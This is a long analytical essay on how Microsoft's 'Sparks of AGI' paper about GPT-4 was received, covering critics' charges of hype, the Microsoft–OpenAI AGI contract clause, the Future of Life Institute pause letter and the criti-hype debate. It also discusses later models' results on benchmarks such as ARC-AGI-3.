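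The charge of unfalsifiability was fairer for claims about the version that Microsoft had tested. That version never became public, so a failed attempt to repeat a result with the public GPT-4 proved little. Readers could still examine the printed conversations, as they did with the faulty proof about the function g, but they couldn't tell how many others the team had left out.

Test questions also become less useful once a model has been trained on them. Marcus passed on a warning from the computer scientist Ernest Davis that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to its training data. If so, a later model could do well on a question because its training data included an earlier user's experiment. The Sparks paper created the same problem for its own best examples. It put the unicorn, the nine eggs and Gandhi's letter on the web in March 2023, and the training data for later models probably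 included descriptions of them. Anyone who wanted to repeat the tests without this problem needed a version of GPT-4 from before the paper.

OpenAI has since withdrawn those versions. A user's list in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the company's developer forum, gives 26 March 2026 as the date the original March 2023 snapshot stopped working in the API, which programmers use to send requests to OpenAI's models. The company's own notice in the thread set 23 October as the shutdown date for the June 2023 snapshot. According to OpenAI's documentation, a model that has been shut down no longer accepts requests through the standard API, although some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity.

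Most readers can no longer examine the system that papers on both sides describe, which hurts the critics as much as Microsoft. Someone who doubts that GPT-4 got only 39% of its base-9 sums right can't easily rerun the test. This difficulty is a reason to put less weight on surprising details that only one group saw, but not a reason to believe the opposite.

### Advertising in the form of research

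Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the Sparks paper was an example of big companies "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches", according to the Khaleej Times reprint of Metz's report. As evidence, he pointed to the introduction, where the team admitted that its approach was subjective and informal. In Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said that the paper "shows some interesting phenomena and then makes some really over-the-top claims". Ringer worried that people who hear a system praised as highly intelligent will trust it even when it is deeply flawed. On the podcast she recorded with Hanna in April, Bender called the paper a "fan fiction novella".

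There is a fair amount of evidence for the critics' view. Bubeck announced the paper in a tweet that ended "time to face it, the sparks of #AGI have been ignited". This was stronger than the paper's claim that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as an early AGI. According to the Khaleej Times, Bubeck and Lee weren't sure what to call GPT-4's behaviour and chose the phrase in the title hoping it would excite other researchers. The team also released the paper without peer review, which Marcus thought its main claim would never have survived.

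Some of this is ordinary in machine learning. Researchers usually post preprints first, as did many who later found fault with GPT-4, and they like catchy titles (*Embers of Autoregression* plays on the "Sparks" title). Bubeck's tweet disclosed that Microsoft got early access for its work on Bing, so he wasn't hiding the commercial connection. Sap's use of the paper's admission of informality is a bit unfair, since a publicity department wouldn't normally open by warning that the work may not meet scientific standards. Wired called the team "candid" about GPT-4's limits. Metz pointed out that claims about AGI can ruin a computer scientist's reputation, so the researchers were taking a personal risk.

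But the slogan reached many more people than the caveats did. A reader had to open a 155-page document to find out that GPT-4 couldn't plan a poem, whereas anyone who saw the title or the tweet got the bold claim. Ringer's description seems about right, in that the observations were interesting but the presentation went well beyond them.

Suppose the paper was partly promotional. Microsoft would have liked people to think GPT-4 was brilliant whether or not it was, so the company's wishes are no evidence about GPT-4 either way. They do affect how far readers should trust the team's evidence, because researchers who hope for striking successes tend to find and publish them. This matters most where readers have to take the team's word, for instance about how the private version behaved or how typical the printed examples were. Readers have much less reason to worry about results they can check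 themselves, such as whether the corrected unicorn has its horn on its head. The failures in the paper deserve extra trust, because the team had no commercial reason to invent GPT-4's bad arithmetic or its wrong directions to an airport McDonald's.

### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

Microsoft also stood to lose something if OpenAI reached AGI. When Microsoft first invested, in 2019, OpenAI said that it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. Willison (2026) traced that wording through seven years of announcements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI later explained on its website that its non-profit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system, as CryptoSlate reported in *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*. If Microsoft was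 promoting GPT-4 by linking it to AGI, that description, taken literally, could have ended the company's right to sell the model.

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, did take them literally. In February 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, in a California court. In his *Complaint* (2024), Musk asserted that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore fell outside the licence that OpenAI had granted Microsoft in September 2020. As evidence he quoted the main sentence of the Sparks paper, which he attributed to "Microsoft's own researchers", and cited GPT-4's exam results, including 77% on a test for advanced sommeliers.

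Musk's argument is weak, because the sentence he quoted describes GPT-4 as incomplete, and an incomplete version of something usually isn't that thing yet. By his own account, it was also up to OpenAI's board to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI. He alleged that the board's new members lacked the expertise to judge, and that Altman had picked them with Microsoft's approval after the old board fired and then reinstated him in November 2023. The technology writer M.G. Siegler expected both companies to reply that GPT-4 was not AGI and that the paper was flawed, and noted that Musk's side was already pointing to their business interest in saying so. Musk thus suspected Microsoft of profiting from the idea that GPT-4 wasn't AGI, whereas critics a year earlier had suspected it of profiting from the idea that GPT-4 nearly was.

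Musk later brought a federal case that also named Microsoft as a defendant. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the court had dismissed his claims because he had brought them too late, a reason unrelated to what GPT-4 was.

The clause is weaker evidence of good faith than it looks. Microsoft's researchers couldn't trigger it by publishing a paper, since only OpenAI's board could declare AGI. The board used the demanding definition in OpenAI's charter, which GPT-4 plainly didn't meet. A 2023 agreement used the $100 billion profit test instead. The Information, in a report Willison quotes, put the most that OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to at roughly that sum. The companies hadn't disclosed the agreement, so it is unclear whether it was in force when the Sparks paper came out, but the phrase "early (yet still incomplete)" was safe under either definition. The phrase was close to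 ideal for Microsoft because it was exciting to customers and didn't threaten the licence. There is no sign that the researchers chose it for that reason. Still, the clause makes it harder to assume that Microsoft could only gain from finding AGI in GPT-4.

The two companies dismantled the clause in stages. In October 2025 they agreed that a panel of independent experts must verify any declaration of AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft would keep its access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including models the panel had verified as AGI. AGI could still end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, but not its use of the models. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the licence would no longer be exclusive, and that its own payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison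 took this to mean that the clause no longer applied. In September, Brockman told reporters that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). The end of the clause removed a practical reason for both companies to define AGI precisely enough for someone to rule on it.

### A map of the world from an untrained network

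Other researchers went beyond complaining about hype and proposed a set of rules. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues at Delft University of Technology published *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* at a leading machine-learning conference in 2024. They warned of spurious "sparks" of AGI but did not cite the Sparks paper. Their main example was a 2023 paper in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported finding maps of the world inside language models.

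Gurnee and Tegmark had used a linear probe. When a language model processes the name of a place, its internal units take on thousands of numerical values. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. Gurnee and Tegmark chose the weights so that the total came as close as possible to the place's latitude or longitude. If the formula also works for places they didn't use to choose the weights, the values must contain information about location. Many readers took their result as evidence that language models were more than stochastic parrots.

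Altmeyer and colleagues got a rough map out of a network that had learned nothing:

1. They took 4,217 places in countries from the top ten of the FIFA football ranking and blurred each coordinate with the formula *blurred value* = 0.5 × *true value* + 0.5 × *random noise*.
2. They combined the blurred coordinates with a few other facts about each place and 490 columns of random numbers, which made 500 inputs in all.
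3. They fed these into a small network with 400 internal units and random settings, and did not train it.
4. They fitted a probe to the network's internal values for 3,374 of the places and used it to predict the coordinates of the other 843.

The predicted locations were roughly correct. Each internal unit held a random mixture of the inputs, but random mixing doesn't destroy information, so the probe could unmix them. Altmeyer and colleagues concluded that a successful probe shows only that a network contains some information, not that it understands geography.

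That conclusion is sound, but the experiment made the network's task very easy. Buenos Aires, at about 58 degrees west, would get a blurred longitude of about −29, give or take two or three, and doubling that gives the true longitude to within about five degrees. The untrained network's input therefore always contained the approximate answer, whereas a language model receives only the name "Buenos Aires". Its training text probably included coordinates, as Altmeyer and colleagues stress, but the model must also have stored something about them during training and linked it to the name.

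Their test about birds was better. They took a language model that other researchers had tuned to classify statements by the US Federal Reserve, and fitted a probe to predict inflation from the model's internal values. Then they gave the model sentences about bird numbers, one of which warned against "drifting into dovelation territory". A model that understood economics shouldn't connect the number of doves with consumer prices. But the probe predicted higher inflation for sentences about growing bird numbers and lower inflation for sentences about declining ones, although the effect was smaller than for sentences about prices.

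Half of the ten sentences in each group of this test came from ChatGPT, and the researchers picked them by hand from a list they had already sorted by the probe's predictions. The test can therefore show that the probe makes such mistakes but not how often. The Sparks team's collection of striking examples has the same weakness.

Neither experiment is a strong reply to the Sparks paper, because Bubeck's team described GPT-4's behaviour and didn't look inside the model or report a map there. Location data in a random network does not explain how GPT-4 found a unicorn's head in altered code, and an untrained network couldn't have written the code at all.

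Altmeyer and colleagues' account of why people see minds in patterns is more relevant, because Bubeck's team judged so much by eye. In a 1944 experiment, people who watched simple shapes move described them as characters in a story. Psychologists have since suggested three reasons: people use their own experience to make sense of what they don't understand, lonely people look for company, and people want to feel competent with the things around them. Altmeyer and colleagues think this wish for competence affects AI experts too, since they are under pressure to master an opaque technology. Gopnik similarly told Metz that everybody anthropomorphises complicated machines, including people who work in the field.

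The habit of attributing minds could explain why a researcher might believe GPT-4 was intelligent even if it wasn't, but it can't show that the belief is false. People correctly attribute minds to each other out of the same habit.

A more useful warning concerns confirmation bias. Researchers who favour an idea tend to ask how well a result fits it, and forget to ask how likely the same result would be if the idea were false. One can write the strength of a piece of evidence as a ratio:

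strength = P(result, if GPT-4 reasons) / P(result, if GPT-4 only recalls and blends)

A result with a ratio close to 1 doesn't help decide between the two. By this measure, GPT-4's rhyming proof about prime numbers is weak evidence of reasoning, and the unicorn's restored horn is much stronger evidence.

Altmeyer and colleagues want researchers to assume that a system is not AGI until the people making the claim show that it is. They ask for precise definitions, tests that a claim could fail, open discussion of researchers' own biases, and outside audits. The Sparks paper meets few of these standards, though it is partly open about bias because it describes GPT-4's failures at length and warns that its own approach is informal.

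The critics base their case on four norms of science that the sociologist Robert Merton set out in 1942. The norm of common ownership of findings counts against the Sparks paper because OpenAI kept the model secret, and the norm of disinterestedness counts against it because Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake. The secrecy also made it difficult to practise organised scepticism, which means suspending judgement until others have examined a claim. But the fourth norm, universalism, forbids accepting or rejecting a claim because of who makes it, so it rules out dismissing the paper merely because it came from Microsoft.

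## How people who expected rapid AGI used the paper

The Future of Life Institute cited the Sparks paper in its pause letter as evidence for a warning. It wanted Microsoft and OpenAI to stop training larger models, but it accepted the two companies' accounts of what GPT-4 could do. Later academic work on catastrophic risk also cites the paper but relies on it less. Some people who thought AGI was near, or had already arrived, found little use for the paper.

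### The sentence with the footnote

The Future of Life Institute wrote in the letter's second paragraph, "Contemporary AI systems are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks." The footnote to that sentence cites the Sparks paper and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4.

Bubeck's team had written that GPT-4's performance on the tasks they gave it was "strikingly close to human-level performance", and that one could reasonably view the model as an early, incomplete AGI. The institute kept the comparison with people in its letter but did not call GPT-4 an AGI, even an early one, and the word "becoming" leaves open how far the process has got. On this point the institute was more cautious than Bubeck had been in his tweet about the paper.

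The letter was less cautious about the evidence. The team had tested one private version of one model, but the letter's sentence covers contemporary AI systems in general. The team had also warned that its approach was informal, and had reported at length that GPT-4 planned badly and made arithmetic mistakes. None of this is in the letter. In the abstract of its own report, OpenAI described GPT-4 as less capable than people in many real-world situations, although it matched them on various exams. The letter's phrase "general tasks" doesn't distinguish between exams and real-world situations.

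The letter opens with a slightly different claim, that AI systems with human-competitive *intelligence* can pose profound risks. To connect this with the sentence about tasks, a reader has to assume that a system that does people's tasks about as well as they do is also about as intelligent. Bender rejected that assumption when she said the Microsoft team's tests lacked construct validity. The institute didn't argue for it, which is understandable in a short public letter.

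Some of the letter's warnings depend on the assumption much more than others. Right after the sentence about tasks, the institute asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace us, and risk losing control of our civilization. The Sparks paper is good evidence for the danger of propaganda, since GPT-4 wrote a letter from Gandhi in support of an electron and could presumably write one in support of anybody. It is weaker evidence that AI could take over all the jobs, because most jobs require reliability and memory from one day to the next.

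"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" offers very little evidence about AI minds that might replace humans. Such minds would probably have to plan over long periods and learn from experience, and the research team found GPT-4 weak or lacking in both. The Future of Life Institute wrote only that such minds might *eventually* replace us, so it was extrapolating from rapid progress, and the paper's comparisons between ChatGPT and GPT-4 cover only one step of that progress.

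The paper is very unlikely to have caused the institute's alarm about AI. The institute used it as new evidence for a case it already had. The letter is dated the day the preprint appeared, and although the staff may have revised the text over the following week, they had been worried for much longer. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, had published a book about advanced AI in 2017, which the letter also cites.

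The institute also did not use the paper to decide which systems the pause should cover. Margaret Mitchell, one of the *Stochastic Parrots* authors, complained that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The institute suggested using the amount of computation in training as the measure. That is easier to measure than intelligence, but OpenAI hadn't disclosed the figure for GPT-4, so outsiders couldn't have told exactly where the line was.

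### The researchers in the footnotes

The institute cited 12 works for its opening claim about profound risks, and within days some of the people who had written them objected.

Bender went through the letter's footnotes on Twitter. The first begins with *Stochastic Parrots*, which she co-wrote, and she pointed out that the paper was about language models, not hypothetical systems with human-competitive intelligence. UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* quotes her argument that the risks described in the paper were the "concentration of power in the hands of few people", the reproduction of oppression, and the systems' energy use, and had never been about AI becoming too powerful. In response to the footnote about human-competitive systems, she called the Sparks paper a "speculative fiction novella" and OpenAI's report ad copy. She was glad that the institute had asked about propaganda,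 but Reuters reported that she found some of the letter's claims "unhinged".

Bender's complaint about how the letter cited *Stochastic Parrots* is much stronger than her joke about the novella, which doesn't identify anything wrong in the *Sparks* paper. Tegmark himself told Reuters that citing people "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", and not that they endorse the letter. By that standard, Bubeck's team would probably have endorsed the sentence about general tasks, or something very close to it, but Bender and her co-authors plainly did not endorse the one about human-competitive intelligence. The institute could reasonably answer that if present systems already do the harm they described, more capable ones could do worse, but *Stochastic Parrots* did not make that argument.

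The four published a joint statement on 31 March, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, and noted that they had proposed these in 2021. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and steered the discussion towards imaginary "powerful digital minds", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

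In a passage that Axbom (2023) reproduced, they said they were not surprised to see such a letter from a "longtermist organization", but were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed it. Longtermists hold that improving the far future is one of the most important things people can do now.

The summary of *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on the website of Gebru's DAIR Institute, presents the main disagreement as one about who is responsible. It says the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations", so regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. The Future of Life Institute's letter had described digital minds that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. The two groups disagreed much more about what they were regulating than about how to regulate it. Both wanted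 outside scrutiny of the companies, and the letter also asks for audits, new regulators and liability for harm caused by AI.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut objected for a different reason. She and a co-author had argued, in the paper the institute cited, that present-day AI could affect decisions about climate change, nuclear war and other existential threats. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. If she is right, the institute could have warned of existential danger without comparing GPT-4 with people. Dan Hendrycks, whose work the letter also cites, stood by the letter and thought it sensible to consider events that seem unlikely but would be devastating.

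A signature on the letter is weak evidence of what the signatory thought of the Sparks paper. Marcus signed, although he had just called the paper a press release. Some early signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer. The institute then began verifying new names.

### Does a warning advertise the product?

Bender and her co-authors complained that the letter spread AI hype. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, made a similar argument in an essay discussed in Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. His term is "criti-hype", which Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, defines as criticism that both needs and feeds the hype about a technology. The critic accepts the seller's inflated account of what the product can do, but concludes that the product is terrible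 instead of wonderful.

UMBAU applied the word to the pause letter and the press coverage that repeated its claims. Bender made the same point about "AI doomerism" in general. She wrote that if software could take over the world, it "must be something amazing", so even a frightening story makes it sound powerful.

Sharma illustrates the damage with software that is supposed to recognise emotions from faces. US senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to pick out dissidents in public with great accuracy. His worry might lead to a ban on its use at protests. But employers could still reject applicants based on its worthless guesses, and the ban would make those guesses seem accurate. Sharma therefore wants critics to begin by asking whether a system works.

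The charge of criti-hype fits emotion recognition well because, as Sharma argues, the software can't do what its makers promise. But GPT-4 could write working programs and explain a proof, and a warning about abilities that a system has isn't hype. A system also doesn't have to be conscious to do people's work, so UMBAU doesn't show that the letter's central claim is nonsense by saying that ChatGPT is a text generator without consciousness. The institute did invite that reply by writing about "digital minds".

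The charge is therefore partly right. "Human-competitive at general tasks" was an exaggeration in March 2023, given how badly GPT-4 did on tasks whose rules were slightly unfamiliar. The citation probably also made the companies' claims more believable, since people don't expect a company's opponents to agree with its praise of its own product.

It is harder to establish whether this helped to sell anything. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that talk of existential risk had caused more hype or investment. Funding for generative AI had risen almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they offered the simpler explanation that ChatGPT both attracted the money and made people worry. They added that more investment wouldn't necessarily distract from present harms, because some of it could go towards fixing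 them.

Their explanation fits the order of events, since ChatGPT came out four months before the letter. But the critics could still be right if warnings only added to the boom, and nobody seems to have measured whether they did. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, also works for the Future of Life Institute. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is relevant because a finding of "no evidence" depends a good deal on how hard someone looked.

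There is somewhat better evidence on the related complaint that such warnings draw attention away from present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a study by Hoes and Gilardi, who found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophes without making them less concerned about current harms. This counts against a simple version of the complaint, in which each person can only worry a fixed amount. It doesn't settle whether the warnings divert resources within ministries or foundations, where staff and budgets are limited.

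Politicians did take up the theme. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* points out that official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of another open letter about extinction. Bareis and Ackerl also mention her when they argue that the idea of catastrophic AI is already shaping policy. The letter, a statement from Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, is a single sentence without footnotes that compares the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It was the warning with the most obvious success among politicians, and it did not rely on the Sparks paper or make any claim about what GPT-4 or any other system could do.

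People also suspected the institute of trying to harm OpenAI. Musk had helped found OpenAI and left on bad terms, and PC Gamer reported that his foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. He signed the letter while preparing his own AI company. Tegmark called the suspicion "hilarious" and said that Musk had no part in drafting the text. It would be odd for the letter to have been meant both to advertise OpenAI's model and to hold the company back, though it could have had both effects.

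Even if the warning advertised GPT-4, it could still be correct. People who are told that a painkiller is strong enough to kill them also learn that it is strong, and some may want it more. Whether the alarm was justified depends on what GPT-4 and its successors could do and on whether such abilities are dangerous.

The more serious problem is double counting. The institute's letter cited the Microsoft researchers' report in a footnote, and thousands of people signed the letter. A newspaper reader could easily have taken the signatures as confirmation from thousands of experts that AI was becoming human-competitive, but the signatures added no new observations of GPT-4. If the Microsoft team had misjudged the model, everyone who relied on the footnote made the same mistake.

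### Citations in later work on catastrophic risk

Some academic papers cite the Sparks paper without relying on it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on whether international law obliges states to regulate AI, mentions a debate about whether systems like GPT-4 are a "nascent and incomplete form of AGI". It reports that Microsoft's researchers claimed to see sparks of AGI and that many people have dismissed such claims as a marketing stunt. The paper continues "regardless" of who is right, because it argues that leading companies are openly trying to build AGI and are getting there faster than anyone expected.

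This passage preserves more of the original claim than the pause letter does, including the word "incomplete" and an acknowledgment that people dispute the claim. The paper's argument also depends less on the claim, since the companies' plans would be the same if nobody had written about sparks. The paper then discusses something Bubeck's team had not reported, an "intelligence explosion" in which an AI improves itself, becomes better at improving itself, and soon far surpasses people.

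Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, and several colleagues also cited the Sparks paper in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), though a citation doesn't show that it changed anyone's mind. By then the Sparks paper was a standard reference for the view that language models had become surprisingly general.

### "Already here"

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google Research, and Peter Norvig, a former director of research at Google, went further than Microsoft's team, though without warning of danger. In an October 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema*, "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here", they argued that the best models of the day had crossed a threshold because they performed competently even on new tasks for which nobody had trained them. They predicted that in a few decades people would recognise these models as the first true examples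 of AGI, just as they now recognise ENIAC, from 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's reasoning is much like that of the Sparks paper, but they argued that current models are already AGI despite their defects, just as ENIAC was a computer despite being slow and unwieldy. Bubeck's team had treated GPT-4's defects as a reason to call it incomplete.

ENIAC was general in a clear sense that a desk calculator was not, because its operators could set it up for practically any kind of calculation. AGI has no equally clear test, so the comparison is helpful only up to a point.

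Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, replied in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). They mainly objected that the people they were answering had lowered the standard for AGI. Marcus had earlier worked out criteria for AGI in consultation with Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, who helped coin the term, and current models failed them, above all on reliability. The models couldn't dependably count, multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess. Marcus and Davis also asked Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who was more optimistic than they were, and he didn't accept that AGI had arrived either.

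Davis and Marcus were especially struck by the claim that the models could competently do "pretty much any information task" that people can do. They countered with examples such as cross-examining a hostile witness and understanding a full-length book. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had limited the claim to tasks that people can pose and answer in ordinary language and whose results they can measure. This protected them a little, since there is no agreed way to score a cross-examination. But multiplication meets all of their conditions, and Davis and Marcus remarked that Marcus's nine-year-old was better at it than a language model.

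Some of their other arguments are weaker. They noted that graphics chips, which were designed for video games, turned out to be useful for training neural networks, and that this doesn't make the chips intelligent. But somebody had to write new software for each new use of the chips, whereas a language model can often take on a new task after reading a sentence of instructions. They also wrote that if language models were AGI, everybody would presumably use them for everything, but engineers still preferred other methods for robotics, planning and much else. Engineers don't use people for everything either, even though people are generally intelligent.

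Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had written that current models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Marcus and Davis answered that nobody can know which parts are most important before somebody has built the whole thing. The most important part may be a detailed picture of the world that a system keeps up to date and uses for planning, in which case the hardest part was still missing. This is their best argument, and it also applies to the Sparks paper, because calling GPT-4 an "early version" of AGI assumes that one knows roughly what the finished version will need.

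### An unimpressed reviewer

People who feared AGI didn't necessarily welcome the paper as proof that they were right. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and takes the risk of human extinction seriously, reviewed it soon after it appeared. He began with the authors' employer ("conflict of interest? what's that?"). He thought they seemed to have set out to argue that GPT-4 was a kind of proto-AGI rather than to explore what it was. He didn't mind this, as long as they also reported its limitations.

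Many of the examples did not impress him. The rhyming proof about prime numbers seemed easy to him, and he thought GPT-4 would have found it harder to write a poem that *doesn't* rhyme. He liked that it could keep track of the rooms in a text adventure and then map them, and he thought its ideas for persuading people to get vaccinated against Covid-19 were far better than what health authorities had done.

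Bubeck's team blamed the failed poem on a lack of planning, but Mowshowitz suspected that GPT-4 was confused about what "reverse" meant and had copied the pattern of an example sentence in the instructions. Both explanations could be true. GPT-4 did put the words of its last line in reverse order, so it can't have misunderstood the instruction completely.

Although Mowshowitz was very worried about AGI, the paper hardly changed his view in either direction. He found GPT-4 impressive in many ways but still thought it was not that close to AGI. He said he was definitely not on "Team Stochastic Parrot", though he could still see "parrot-like shapes" in some of its answers.

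Some of his readers were more alarmed, mainly about what somebody might add to GPT-4. One thought that the model was intelligent but needed memory and continuous learning, which might not be very hard to add. Bubeck's list of missing parts was almost the same. Another reader feared that a single conceptual breakthrough could quickly turn a system like GPT-4 into a superintelligence.

### People who judged the models for themselves

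Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies systems like GPT-4, did more than anyone else that spring to make fear of AI respectable. He left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely. Swoboda and colleagues say he left because he was concerned about the potentially devastating effects of Google's own AI systems, which Microsoft's researchers had not been testing. Hinton had worked on such networks for decades and could judge what they could do without the preprint.

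Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, also defended the letter. He told Murray, who interviewed him for the university, that he doubted a worldwide pause was possible but thought the letter was useful for raising awareness. He also said that systems like GPT-4 seemed to be "closing in rapidly" on AGI. That is close to the claim in the Sparks paper, but he did not refer to the paper.

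The public was already using GPT-4 when the preprint appeared, so the paper's own influence is hard to isolate. Someone who became convinced in April 2023 that AGI was near may have read about the paper's unicorn drawing, used GPT-4 themselves, or done both.

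## Whether later systems bear out the words "early version"

Anyone who decided in April 2023 that AGI was near was making a forecast, and so was the Microsoft team when it called GPT-4 an early version of AGI. For those words to hold, two things have to be true:

1. AGI arrives, or at least comes close.
2. It descends from GPT-4 in a way that matters, so that developers get there by adding what GPT-4 lacked instead of starting again with something else.

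Either condition could fail without the other. If somebody reached AGI by simulating a human brain, GPT-4 would not have been an early version of it. If language models improved for decades but never became generally intelligent, GPT-4 would have been an early version of those later models, but not of AGI.

### Monkeys, ladders and the moon

People had been calling AI systems first steps for decades. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell gives several examples, including IBM's description of its Watson system as "a first step into cognitive systems". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, borrowing a term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, called this the first-step fallacy. The fallacy is to assume that all work on machine intelligence lies along one line ending in AI, so that any improvement counts as progress towards it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to saying that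 the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

Mitchell was writing about systems that do something amazing in a narrow area. Deep Blue is a good example, since it could only play chess and contributed almost nothing to GPT-4. Mitchell's objection is weaker against GPT-4, because Bubeck's team based their claim on its breadth.

Marcus's remark about the better ladder is harder to answer because he grants that the ladder is better. He used it again in his May 2023 slides, *AI isn’t over yet nor yet in the right place*, and asked what should come next if "our ever-taller ladders" wouldn't reach AGI. The slides list what he thought language models lacked at any size. For example, developers couldn't add new knowledge to a model bit by bit and typically had to retrain the whole model.

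Marcus's forecasts over the following years varied in their pessimism. In 2023 he agreed with Yann LeCun that GPT-4 was an "off-ramp" from the road to AGI. A year later, in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he wrote that language models "on their own" were not the answer. By December 2025 he was calling them a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

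The words "early version" would be false if developers had to abandon GPT-4's approach to reach general intelligence. The words could still be true if language models just weren't enough on their own, because developers could keep them and add to them. Bubeck's team could have agreed that language models weren't enough, since they had called GPT-4 incomplete and listed what it lacked.

### New theorems and office work

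"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" suggested that producing new knowledge, such as a theorem, might be the only real test, and acknowledged that GPT-4 failed it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, has produced new knowledge of this kind.

In 2023 GPT-4 put a textbook proof about prime numbers into verse, whereas Astra has helped to prove new theorems about them. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, but close pairs never run out. For more than a decade, the best known result was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced this to 240. OpenAI announced in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model had then helped to bring it down to 186. The model also improved a term, unchanged for more than 80 years, in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes.

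Within days, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that a stronger internal model produced the proof. Astra put it into a form that a computer could check, and verified it. The result is good evidence of where OpenAI's models were heading, but it doesn't show that the model on sale could have found the proof.

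Astra's results on broader tests are less even. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems, but 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects. On AutomationBench, a test of professional work, Astra scored 41.4%, up from 18.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave both models an overall score of 61 on its index and found that Astra was worse than Sol at some tasks, including answering banking support questions, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

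On this evidence, the first condition looks much closer to true than it did in 2023. A system that helps prove new theorems goes well beyond anything Bubeck's team saw. But a score of 41% on a test of professional work doesn't show that Astra meets the demanding definition in OpenAI's charter.

### Why Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The result that attracted the most attention came from ARC-AGI-3, the latest of the tests that grew out of François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. It consists of small games without instructions. The player has to explore, find out what the controls do, guess the goal and then reach it. By contrast, when GPT-4 successfully used a set of invented commands, somebody had first explained them in English.

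Models from earlier in 2026 could hardly play. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's score as either 62.7% or 99.9%.

The difference comes from the harness, which is the software that connects a model to the game. A game can take hundreds of moves, so the software has to send the model many separate requests. The model remembers nothing from one request to the next except what the software passes back to it. The two harnesses pass back different things:

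- ARC Prize's standard harness gives the model the notes that it chose to write down for itself, and drops the rest of its reasoning.
- The harness built around OpenAI's own features also keeps the model's hidden reasoning. When the record becomes too long, the software condenses it.

With the standard harness, Astra had to rely on its notes from one turn to the next, and it had to work out again anything it hadn't written down. Consistent with this explanation, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with OpenAI's harness on the games it solved with both.

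The amount of reasoning mattered much less than the memory. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, 34 points higher than in the standard harness with reasoning at maximum. At "none" it would have had little hidden reasoning to keep, so much of the benefit probably came from a fuller record of the game.

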